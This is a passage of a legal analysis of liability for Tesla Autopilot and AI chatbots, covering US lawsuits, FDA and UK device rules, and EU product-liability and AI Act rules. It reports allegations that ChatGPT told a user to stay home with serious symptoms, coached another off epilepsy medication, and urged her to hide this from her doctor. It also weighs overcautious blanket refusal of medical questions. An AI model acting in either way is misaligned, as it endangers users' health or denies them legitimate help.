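Tesla won two California trials in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who said that Autopilot had swerved into a kerb on a city street and that the airbag had injured her face. In October another jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed a driver who had been drinking. The October trial was the first over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

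One difference is that the Miami victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that if a driver had sued and the jury had divided the blame the same way, the driver would have received nothing in most states. But in California the driver could still have recovered a third of the damages, so the rules on shared fault do not explain why Tesla paid nothing there.

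The plaintiffs' claims may explain more about the verdicts. In both California cases, the plaintiffs said the car had malfunctioned and veered off course. A jury that blamed the driver, or doubted that Autopilot was responsible, had little reason to find against Tesla. The Miami plaintiffs could accept that McGee was careless, because they argued Tesla should have designed Autopilot for careless drivers. Three trials are too few to be sure which difference mattered most.

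Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has settled other cases before they reached a jury. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported one settlement in September. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injuring his brother. According to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026), the judge had let a fraud claim proceed based on the name "Autopilot" and Musk's statements. The settlement terms are confidential.

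Tesla also faces class actions from buyers who say it misled them about self-driving, whether or not they were in a crash. It has asked a federal appeals court to decertify the classes, arguing that there is no proof every buyer saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### California's case over the names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car manufacturers and dealers in the state, so it could act against Tesla's advertising without a claim from an injured driver. In November 2023, it accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves.

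At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers argued that numerous disclosures told drivers to supervise the car, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. They also said that "Full Self-Driving Capability" described what the cars would be able to do after future software updates.

An administrative law judge rejected this defence in November 2025 and found that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the California DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

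Tesla complied, and the California DMV announced in February 2026 that neither suspension would take effect (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January, according to Electrek, it had also discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. At about the same time, it replaced the one-off $8,000 purchase of Full Self-Driving with a $99 monthly subscription. Together, these changes gave drivers who wanted automated steering a new reason to subscribe.

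The remedy mainly changed how Tesla describes its cars. The DMV did not require a geofence or better driver monitoring. The new name is odd, because a car that needs constant supervision is not fully driving itself. But it puts the limitation where every buyer will see it, unlike the manual.

### What carries over to chatbots

Bloom's reasoning about marketing and warnings could apply to chatbots with little change. If a developer says that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, a claimant could answer, as the Miami plaintiffs did, that the real danger is relying on the product for a task the developer promoted, and that the promotion made this danger less obvious. A notice that only tells users to check the answers might count as an instruction rather than a warning. Other judges applying Florida law could follow her on both points but don't have to.

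OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, but Tesla did not argue this about the Model S. Claimants against OpenAI therefore have to win an argument that the Miami plaintiffs did not need to make.

The Miami jury blamed the driver, McGee, for most of what happened, but the victims, Angulo and Benavides, were innocent bystanders. In most of the chatbot lawsuits, the person harmed was the user, whose own conduct could reduce the damages. The suits over the Florida State University shooting also involve bystanders, but a jury may be less willing to make a company share the blame with a murderer than with a driver who dropped his phone.

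A car's software can check its location against a map, but a chatbot has no equivalent way to check whether a subject is off limits, because the same question about a fatal dose might come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in danger. A claimant suing over a chatbot would therefore find it harder to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed than the Miami plaintiffs, who could point to Super Cruise.

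Companies' responses to repeated misuse are easier to compare. Tesla recorded McGee's 23 lockouts but let him clear each one by stopping for a moment. The Raines allege that OpenAI flagged 377 of their son's messages without ending a conversation. A developer that ends a dangerous conversation could face the same criticism as Tesla if the user can continue in a new chat.

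## Chatbots and medical advice

OpenAI offers a health service that it says is not for diagnosis or treatment, which are the main reasons people see a doctor. Medical-device regulators have long dealt with such disclaimers, and they give them little weight when the seller's conduct contradicts them. But their rules may not cover a general-purpose chatbot. People who say that ChatGPT's medical advice harmed them have sued OpenAI, accusing it of selling an unsafe product and of practising medicine without a licence.

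### ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare

ChatGPT Health is a separate space inside ChatGPT for conversations about health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) offered it for understanding recent test results, preparing for doctors' appointments, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance plans. Users can connect apps such as Apple Health, MyFitnessPal and Function, a lab-testing service, and users in the United States can also connect their medical records. ChatGPT can then use this data to answer questions such as "How's my cholesterol trending?", one of OpenAI's examples.

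OpenAI also states in the announcement that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and is meant to support medical care, not replace it. The same announcement gives readers reasons to trust the answers. OpenAI says that more than 260 physicians advised on the product over two years and commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times, and it promises "support that people can trust". It tests the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, but the announcement gives no score or error rate.

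Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later. It is partly for hospitals and insurers, but Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* explains that individuals can also connect their medical records and wellness data to Claude, as they can with ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to health professionals for personal guidance.

Explaining an abnormal test result comes close to making a diagnosis. Suppose a man uploads a blood test and asks what his high glucose reading means. If ChatGPT replies with the textbook fact that doctors use readings in that range to diagnose diabetes, he will probably conclude that he has it.

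### How the FDA decides what a health product is for

In the United States, a product is a medical device if the seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software can qualify. Many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell them, so the maker of a health app has a reason to deny that the app has a medical purpose even if it doesn't expect a lawsuit.

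The FDA does not have to accept the denial. Under 21 CFR 801.4, a product's intended use depends on the company's "objective intent", meaning the intent shown by its words and conduct, whatever it privately had in mind. The FDA can consider advertisements, spoken statements by the company's representatives, and the product's design and distribution. It can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it does not advertise.

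The rule limits that last kind of evidence. If the FDA has already authorised a device for one use, it will not conclude that the company intends another merely because the company knows that health professionals use the device that way. This protects, for example, the maker of an authorised heart monitor that some doctors use for a different condition. It would not protect a company whose unauthorised app is popular with patients at home.

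In 1985, a federal appeals court took a similar approach to powders that imitated cocaine. The sellers had labelled them as incense that was not for drug use, but the court considered how they were actually sold and treated them as drugs.

The table applies the rule to ChatGPT Health.

| Evidence | What OpenAI did | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Stated that Health is not for diagnosis or treatment | No medical purpose |
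| Advertising | Offered help with test results, appointments, diet and exercise | A mixture of education, wellness and possibly medical use |
| Representatives' statements | Let an executive describe using ChatGPT during cancer treatment | Use by people who are seriously ill |
| Design | Connected the service to medical records and used doctors' feedback | Answers about a particular person's health |
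| Known use | Announced that 230 million people a week ask about health and wellness | Widespread health use, some of it only wellness |

At an OpenAI event in January 2026, the executive said she would "take off my hat as an OpenAI executive" and talk as a patient, and that she had "really leaned on ChatGPT" while being treated for breast cancer. Her experience may well have been good, and relying on a chatbot to prepare for appointments is different from relying on it to choose a treatment. But a company can't easily claim that an executive at its own event was speaking only for herself.

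Given this evidence, OpenAI's statement about diagnosis is not conclusive. But the evidence does not prove that Health is a medical device, because most of the uses OpenAI named could be described as education or wellness.

### The 2026 guidance on wellness and decision support

Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 by excluding several kinds of health software. On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA published revised guidance on two of them.

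The wellness guidance covers low-risk products that the seller offers only for a healthy lifestyle, such as help with sleep, weight or fitness. The FDA is now less strict about wearable devices that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, as long as they do not pierce the skin and the company does not present the figures as a basis for diagnosis or treatment. The seller's description of a product therefore affects how the FDA treats it. ChatGPT Health's exercise and meal suggestions easily fit the wellness category, but an explanation of somebody's abnormal scan does not.

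The guidance on decision support covers software that makes recommendations to health professionals. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must let professionals examine the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The 2026 version is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. This could help Anthropic sell Claude to hospitals. It does little to help apps that advise patients directly, because Congress limited the exclusion to tools for professionals. The reasoning is that patients, unlike doctors, often can't recognize a bad recommendation.

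The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so a single chatbot could offer exercise plans that don't need the agency's permission and a diagnostic tool that does.

### The UK regulator's rule on disclaimers

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, says in its guidance that a company cannot rely on a general statement such as "this product is not a medical device" if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere in its labelling or promotional material. A disclaimer can still clarify a product's purpose if it is consistent with the rest of the marketing.

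For example, a company could label a symptom diary "not for diagnosis" if the app only stored what users typed, but it could not use that label for an app it advertised as able to spot the early signs of a stroke. The guidance also covers implied claims, so replacing the word "stroke" with a picture of an ambulance would not solve the problem.

OpenAI has not had to defend its launch announcement under this test, because it initially kept ChatGPT Health out of the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. It gave no reason. Device rules may explain the decision, but so may the strict laws on health data in these places.

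### Why a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the rules

Both regulators start with the use for which the seller offers the product. This approach works better for a thermometer than for a chatbot, because the ordinary version of ChatGPT will discuss a rash but also other subjects, such as tax or literature. A tool does not become a medical device merely because somebody uses it for medicine. For example, the maker of a magnifying glass does not need the FDA's permission just because a customer uses it to examine a mole.

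Other policies are more permissive. The FDA does not treat general patient education as a device function. It has also said it does not intend to enforce device requirements against apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. That policy predates chatbots that can discuss a symptom for weeks, but a developer could argue that its chatbot does much the same thing as those apps.

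The defence that a chatbot is a general-purpose product is weaker for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched specifically for health. The 230 million figure also weakens OpenAI's position more in the launch announcement than it would in an internal report, because OpenAI used it to introduce a product for those people.

Even if a chatbot is an unauthorised device, an injured user cannot sue to enforce the federal statute, because Congress left enforcement to the government. The user has to bring a state-law claim and may be able to use the regulatory breach as evidence. A 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, largely protects devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review from state-law claims about their design and warnings, but a company that avoids the review by denying a medical purpose cannot claim that protection.

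### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, then a pastor in Florida, spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. He alleges that it repeatedly dismissed his concerns and told him to rest at home in a recliner. On 13 July 2025 he asked about groin pain, which it described as minor. Hours later he was in intensive care with blood clots in his lungs. Quartz (2026) reports these allegations from the complaint he filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026.

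Winters says that ChatGPT contributed to his clots as well as delaying his treatment. According to the complaint, a doctor who treated him attributed the clots partly to the long periods of inactivity ChatGPT had encouraged. When members of his church urged him to go to hospital, it allegedly told him that his recovery at home was something "most people (including well-meaning church members) simply don't understand". He also accuses OpenAI of exploiting his religious beliefs to keep him using the product. He lost his job because of the illness.

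Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) makes eight claims, including negligence and breaches of California's consumer-protection and privacy laws. The defendants are the OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the case has joined the coordinated ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco, which include the Raines' case and others that have yet to reach a verdict.

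The marketing claims in the complaint are mainly about safety. According to MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026), Winters alleges that OpenAI told the public that GPT-4o, the model he used, had "safety systems, guardrails, and escalation mechanisms" to identify people in a possible medical crisis and encourage them to get help. If he can prove that OpenAI said this, it would help his case more than a slogan about expert answers, because it describes the protection he says failed. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, one of his lawyers also says that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a resource for people seeking medical information.

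OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health six months after he went into hospital, so it cannot have influenced him. But besides damages, Winters wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety, and to order tighter restrictions on what ChatGPT can say about diagnosis and treatment.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He said the terms of service make this explicit, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs professional attention.

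The reply shows how OpenAI might use its terms in court. The company could argue that it warned Winters in its terms, that he misused ChatGPT by relying on it instead of a doctor, or that he shares the blame. All three arguments depend on what he saw before July 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reworded its policy on advice that requires a licence, so he cannot have seen the current version by then.

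Winters's best answer is the chatbot's alleged behaviour. A user might read once that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor, then hear from ChatGPT every day that he doesn't need one. The salesmen in the Chloromycetin case similarly undermined the drug's printed warning, but ChatGPT could also respond to each of Winters's doubts as it arose. If the conversations happened as he describes, a jury could find that ChatGPT's replies made its warning ineffective.

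### Practising medicine without a licence

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) summarises Winters's argument that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence. This argument is attractive to claimants because licensing law mostly concerns what someone does, so an unlicensed person who diagnoses and treats patients cannot make it lawful by putting up a sign saying that he is not a doctor.

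The idea had appeared in earlier chatbot cases. McGuireWoods (2025) described an "unconventional" claim that OpenAI had competed unfairly by offering a product that effectively practised psychotherapy. In May 2026 a Texas couple sued OpenAI over their son's fatal overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, they alleged unlicensed practice and relied on a California law that bars AI from appearing to give advice from a licensed medical professional.

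Winters uses the licensing law to support a claim of negligence per se, in which a claimant relies on the breach of a statute to help prove carelessness. In California the claimant has to show four things:

- The defendant broke the law.
- The breach caused the injury.
- The law was meant to prevent that kind of injury.
- The claimant is one of the people it was meant to protect.

The last two should be easy, since states license doctors to protect patients from bad treatment. The other two are harder. California forbids unlicensed people to diagnose or treat illness, and OpenAI can reply that it provided information through software and didn't treat anyone. It might cite a 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who became seriously ill after relying on it. That publisher, however, never discussed with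 them the particular mushrooms they had picked.

Causation is an older problem. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court considered the case of a chiropractor who had treated a patient without a medical licence and allegedly left her paralysed. The court held that the missing licence was not itself evidence of negligence, because a licence would not have changed what he did to her. She had to prove that he lacked the skill or care of a competent doctor. New York's legislature later changed the rule for unlicensed medical practice, but the court's reasoning remains a good objection. Winters's injury depends on whether the chatbot's advice was bad, and a licence would not have changed the advice.

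California already gives one kind of medical disclaimer legal effect. It allows people without a medical licence, such as some alternative practitioners, to offer certain treatments if they tell clients in writing that they are not licensed doctors and the clients acknowledge it. But the exemption does not cover someone who recommends stopping a prescription drug, or whose diagnosis and treatment put the client at risk of serious harm. The legislature had human practitioners in mind, and a court may decide that the provision does not apply to software. It is still a sensible model, because the disclosure protects practitioners when their advice is low-risk but not when it is of the most dangerous kind.

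In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told them to give helpful medical information without giving regulated advice, to be clear about their limitations, and to recommend a professional when appropriate. If the conversations happened as Winters alleges, they broke all of these rules.

A claimant could use the Model Spec as evidence that OpenAI knew what a safer answer looked like. The Texas couple similarly argue that the personal medical advice their son received "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". OpenAI could reply that the rules show it was trying to be careful, and that a company should not be punished for setting a high standard. That reply would be more convincing if OpenAI could show that its models usually met the standard.

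### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy. According to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026), by 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week in Chinese, and she told it she regarded it as a friend. After Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews.

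Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, allege that ChatGPT helped her plan how to come off the drug. No doctor had recommended this, according to the complaint reported in KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026). She had seizures as she cut down, and ChatGPT allegedly told her that her symptoms were part of recovery. It also allegedly advised her to hide the plan from her doctor before an appointment in January 2026 and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died in February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

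The parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 27 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they bring eight claims, including negligence, product liability and wrongful death, and want damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's safeguards for medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they also accuse ChatGPT of "effectively practicing medicine without a license".

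News reports of the suit mention no particular advertisement. The parents allege that OpenAI put engagement and growth ahead of safety, and their lawyer has criticised ChatGPT for presenting itself as a "comforting and knowledgeable and warm guide". These allegations are closer to the design claims in the Raine case than to a claim that OpenAI broke a promise. OpenAI may also find them harder to answer with a disclaimer, because a sentence in the terms does not change the tone of thousands of conversations.

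The New York Times found from Wan's chat logs that she raised concerns about reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to consult and trust her doctors but mostly did not, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). OpenAI can argue from the logs that ChatGPT sometimes gave the right warning and she decided to ignore it. Her parents can reply that she kept asking because she was unsure, and that the answers she usually received made the occasional warning easy to dismiss.

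They may also argue that ChatGPT gave her a false idea of what doctors accept. In an earlier exchange about another medicine, it had told her that some doctors tolerated patients adjusting their own doses, and had used a technical-sounding name for the practice. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard the term.

Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, around the time she died. The retirement may reduce the need for an order changing ChatGPT, but it is not a defence to a claim for damages, because manufacturers remain responsible for older models after releasing improved ones.

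Causation could be difficult to prove here too. People with epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medication, and no court has tested the allegation that reducing hers contributed to her death. But the FDA's label for the drug carries a warning that stopping abruptly may make seizures more frequent.

ChatGPT allegedly spent weeks helping a user plan to stop taking a prescription drug. OpenAI will presumably argue that this is a treatment decision, which its terms exclude, but the terms may matter less than the help ChatGPT allegedly gave. If OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT to stop helping, a jury may wonder why the company relied on the user to enforce the rule.

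### Access, choice and refusals

Many people find chatbots useful for health questions. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* reports that the share of US adults who use one for health information doubled in a year to 32%. A chatbot is available at any hour, can explain a hospital letter as often as the reader needs, and costs far less than an appointment. It can also help people prepare good questions for their doctor, which may lead to better care.

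If liability made developers refuse all medical questions, some people would be worse off, and few of them would appear in a lawsuit. Suppose 50 people with a dangerous symptom ask a chatbot whether they should go to hospital, and 30 would have gone without its advice. The chatbot correctly tells 45 to go and wrongly tells 5 to stay at home, and everyone follows its advice. If the same share of each group would have gone anyway, the chatbot sends 18 extra people to hospital and keeps away 3 who would otherwise have gone.

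| | Would have gone anyway | Would have stayed at home |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly told to go (45) | 27, no change | 18 helped |
| Wrongly told to stay (5) | 3 harmed | 2, no change |

These invented figures show why a developer might become too cautious. It could face lawsuits from the 3 but would receive no payment from the 18. Refusing all 50 questions would remove the risk of a lawsuit but leave 15 more people at home with a dangerous symptom.

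The danger that developers will stop giving medical advice depends on the kind of claim. In a negligence or design case, a wrong answer alone would not be enough for the 3 to win, so a developer with good safeguards could go on answering. The licensing theory is more worrying because, if giving personal medical advice is itself unlawful, a developer has the same problem however good its advice is, and the obvious solution is to stop giving it. Courts could avoid much of this problem by following the reasoning in the New York chiropractor's case and requiring proof that the advice fell below a competent standard.

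Winters says ChatGPT argued against the people who wanted him to go to hospital, and Wan's parents say it advised her to keep a secret from her doctor. Neither allegation resembles an honest mistake about an ambiguous symptom. A developer could train a model never to do either of these things while still letting it explain cholesterol results. That would be a much narrower remedy than suspending ChatGPT Health, which would also take the service away from people who use it to prepare for appointments.

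These lawsuits can't show whether current models already avoid such behaviour, because both concern GPT-4o. Pusateri's statement that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor is plausible, but an error rate for ChatGPT Health, measured by someone other than OpenAI, would be better evidence.

Adults are also entitled to refuse treatment, to weigh a drug's side effects against its benefits, and to ask questions their doctors would rather they didn't. Wan had understandable reasons for wanting to speak more fluently, and a chatbot that answered every such question with a lecture would be disrespectful and useless. But she needed to know the risk to decide properly, and her doctor was best placed to explain it. If ChatGPT told her not to involve the doctor, as her parents allege, it left her with less of the information she needed to choose for herself.

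## European Union rules on purpose and liability

OpenAI initially kept ChatGPT Health out of the European Economic Area, but it and its competitors offer general-purpose chatbots there under terms that disclaim warranties. Three sets of EU rules affect how far those terms protect the companies. The new Product Liability Directive requires a company to compensate people harmed by a defective product, whatever its contract says. The AI Act bases a company's safety duties partly on how it describes its product. Consumer law can make a company's advertising claims part of what it owes its customers.

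The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. The other rules are in directives, which each state has to turn into national law.

### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaced the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Like those rules, it imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove only the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

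The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products released before that date, so neither law applied to products released on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. Existing chatbots may not stay under the old rules for long, because a substantially modified product counts as newly released, even if the modification is a software update.

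The Directive explicitly treats software as a product. According to recital 13, it doesn't matter whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. (Recitals are explanations before the articles, which courts use to interpret a law but which are not binding.) It also doesn't matter whether the customer pays, as long as the company supplies the product commercially. OpenAI's argument in Florida that ChatGPT is not a product would therefore be much weaker in Europe.

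Developers might get around this by arguing that a chatbot's bad advice is information, which Recital 13 also excludes, as it does the content of an e-book. A claimant could reply that the advice exists only because the software ran, and that the same recital describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution". Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in the Garcia case between an app's design and the ideas expressed in it, and European courts may find the distinction just as hard to apply.

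### Presentation, warnings and foreseeable use

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large can expect, not what the injured person believed. It must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation and its reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers therefore gives the public reason to expect more safety.

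It is harder for a developer to lower those expectations with a disclaimer. According to recital 31, warnings "cannot be considered sufficient to make an otherwise defective product safe", and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" might still affect what the public expects from an answer about history, but it would not excuse a developer for leaving out a safeguard that people are entitled to expect.

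Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Recital 31 gives as examples a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. Recital 46, which concerns obvious malfunctions, extends foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The word "lawful" might have mattered in a case like LeBouef, where the American judges disregarded the driver's speeding. But someone who uses a chatbot for a forbidden purpose often breaks only a contract, so a use restriction should not by itself make the use unforeseeable.

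The restriction may still help the developer blame the user. Under Article 13, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage, but other people's conduct does not reduce it. In the Key Largo case, Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages because the jury put the rest of the blame on the driver. Under Article 13, the driver's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the two people standing beside the parked car, although Tesla might have been able to recover a share from him afterwards.

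### What a contract cannot exclude, and which losses are left out

Under Article 15, member states must ensure that no "contractual provision" limits or excludes a company's liability to an injured person. A liability cap or an "as is" clause therefore has no effect on a claim under the Directive. National law cannot cap the liability either. The American rule in section 18 of the Restatement is similar but covers only harm to people, while Article 15 also covers damaged property and lost data.

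Companies can still divide the cost among themselves without affecting the injured person's claim. A manufacturer that has paid an injured person may be able to recover money from another company that is also liable. If the manufacturer uses a small firm's software as a component, the two can agree that the manufacturer will not recover money from the firm.

The Directive covers only some kinds of damage, and only individuals can claim.

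| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Damaged property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Only if the data is not used for work |
| Purely financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

People can claim for property they use partly for work, but not for data used that way. Suppose faulty software overheats a designer's laptop, which she uses for both work and films. She can claim for the laptop and the cost of recovering her holiday photographs, but not for recovering her clients' files or a spreadsheet that she uses for both household bills and her business.

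The exclusion of financial loss matters more for chatbots. As in the United States, someone who pays a tax penalty because of a chatbot's mistake cannot recover the money under product liability law. They have to rely on national law or consumer law instead, and Article 15 does not protect them against a liability cap.

The Directive makes defects easier to prove for the losses it covers. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

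Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and many were behind schedule in late summer. The law firm Reed Smith counted them in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026):

- Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.
- Twelve states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along and expecting to adopt theirs in the autumn.
- Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken only first steps.
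- Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Some of these states have probably passed their laws since. In those that have not, a claimant may have to persuade a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the new Directive, because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company.

### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act mainly imposes duties that companies must meet before anyone is hurt. Regulators can fine companies that fail to meet them, but the Act does not itself give people who are hurt a claim for compensation.

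The most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must, for example, manage the system's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including some in education, policing, credit scoring and employment, such as filtering job applications. These uses are legal as long as the companies involved meet their duties.

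A system falls under Annex III only if a listed use is part of its intended purpose. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider specifies that use in its instructions, "promotional or sales materials and statements", and technical documentation. The definition therefore includes advertisements, whereas in Leichtamer, the Jeep case, the Ohio court had to explain why the jury could consider the commercials.

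Under the AI Act, using a system for something other than its intended purpose counts as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if people could predictably be expected to do it. A chatbot therefore does not become a high-risk system merely because employers predictably use it to choose staff against the developer's wishes. This gives developers more reason to forbid a use under the AI Act than under the Product Liability Directive, where foreseeable misuse counts against them.

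### When a business ignores the restriction

Suppose a developer consistently forbids customers to use its chatbot for hiring, but one of them does so anyway. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The original developer is no longer the provider of that particular system.

The developer would normally have to help the new provider. Since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the developer is exempt from this duty if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

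Here a use restriction reduces the developer's legal duties. The customer must then show, without the developer's documents, that a system it did not build meets the high-risk requirements. Most customers probably couldn't, so the restriction effectively bans the use. That seems fair if the developer has never suggested the forbidden use.

Customers might not know that they have become providers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical company where an employee screens CVs with Copilot although Microsoft's policy forbids it. Managers may learn of it only when a rejected applicant demands to see her data. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called these provisions a "massive time bomb". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether one employee's unauthorised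 use is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

In paragraph 12 of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by "merely asserting" in its terms that it excludes high-risk uses if its "overall presentation, examples, or product positioning" promotes them. This would prevent a developer from advertising its chatbot for hiring, forbidding hiring in the contract, and leaving its customers with the provider's duties. Any limits should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

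The Commission also says that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed" to include them. This applies particularly when the system is capable of those uses and they are foreseeable. A capable general-purpose chatbot could therefore be a high-risk system even if its developer never mentions a high-risk use such as hiring.

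This second rule is more open to challenge, because silence about a use is not obviously a statement that the provider intends it. Contradictory marketing fits the Act's definition easily, since the definition includes promotional material. Before the draft appeared, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance made a similar point in the CEE Legal Matters article, distinguishing a system designed for a high-risk purpose from one whose provider merely doesn't prevent that use. The Commission could reply that a company that sells a tool for everything intends customers to use it for everything. The draft also blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse by using foreseeability to decide what the provider intended.

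The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), reads paragraph 12 as creating a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and says this presumption "may set a high bar". It notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly promote their products for recruitment, legal research or decisions by public bodies.

In its chapter on Annex III, the European Commission explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human review. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but not ranking applicants. Anthropic allows some high-stakes uses if a human is involved, and CEE Legal Matters points out that regulators might treat permission for a high-risk use as evidence that the provider intends it. A developer might then ban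 such uses completely rather than set conditions that would make them safer.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including many medical devices.

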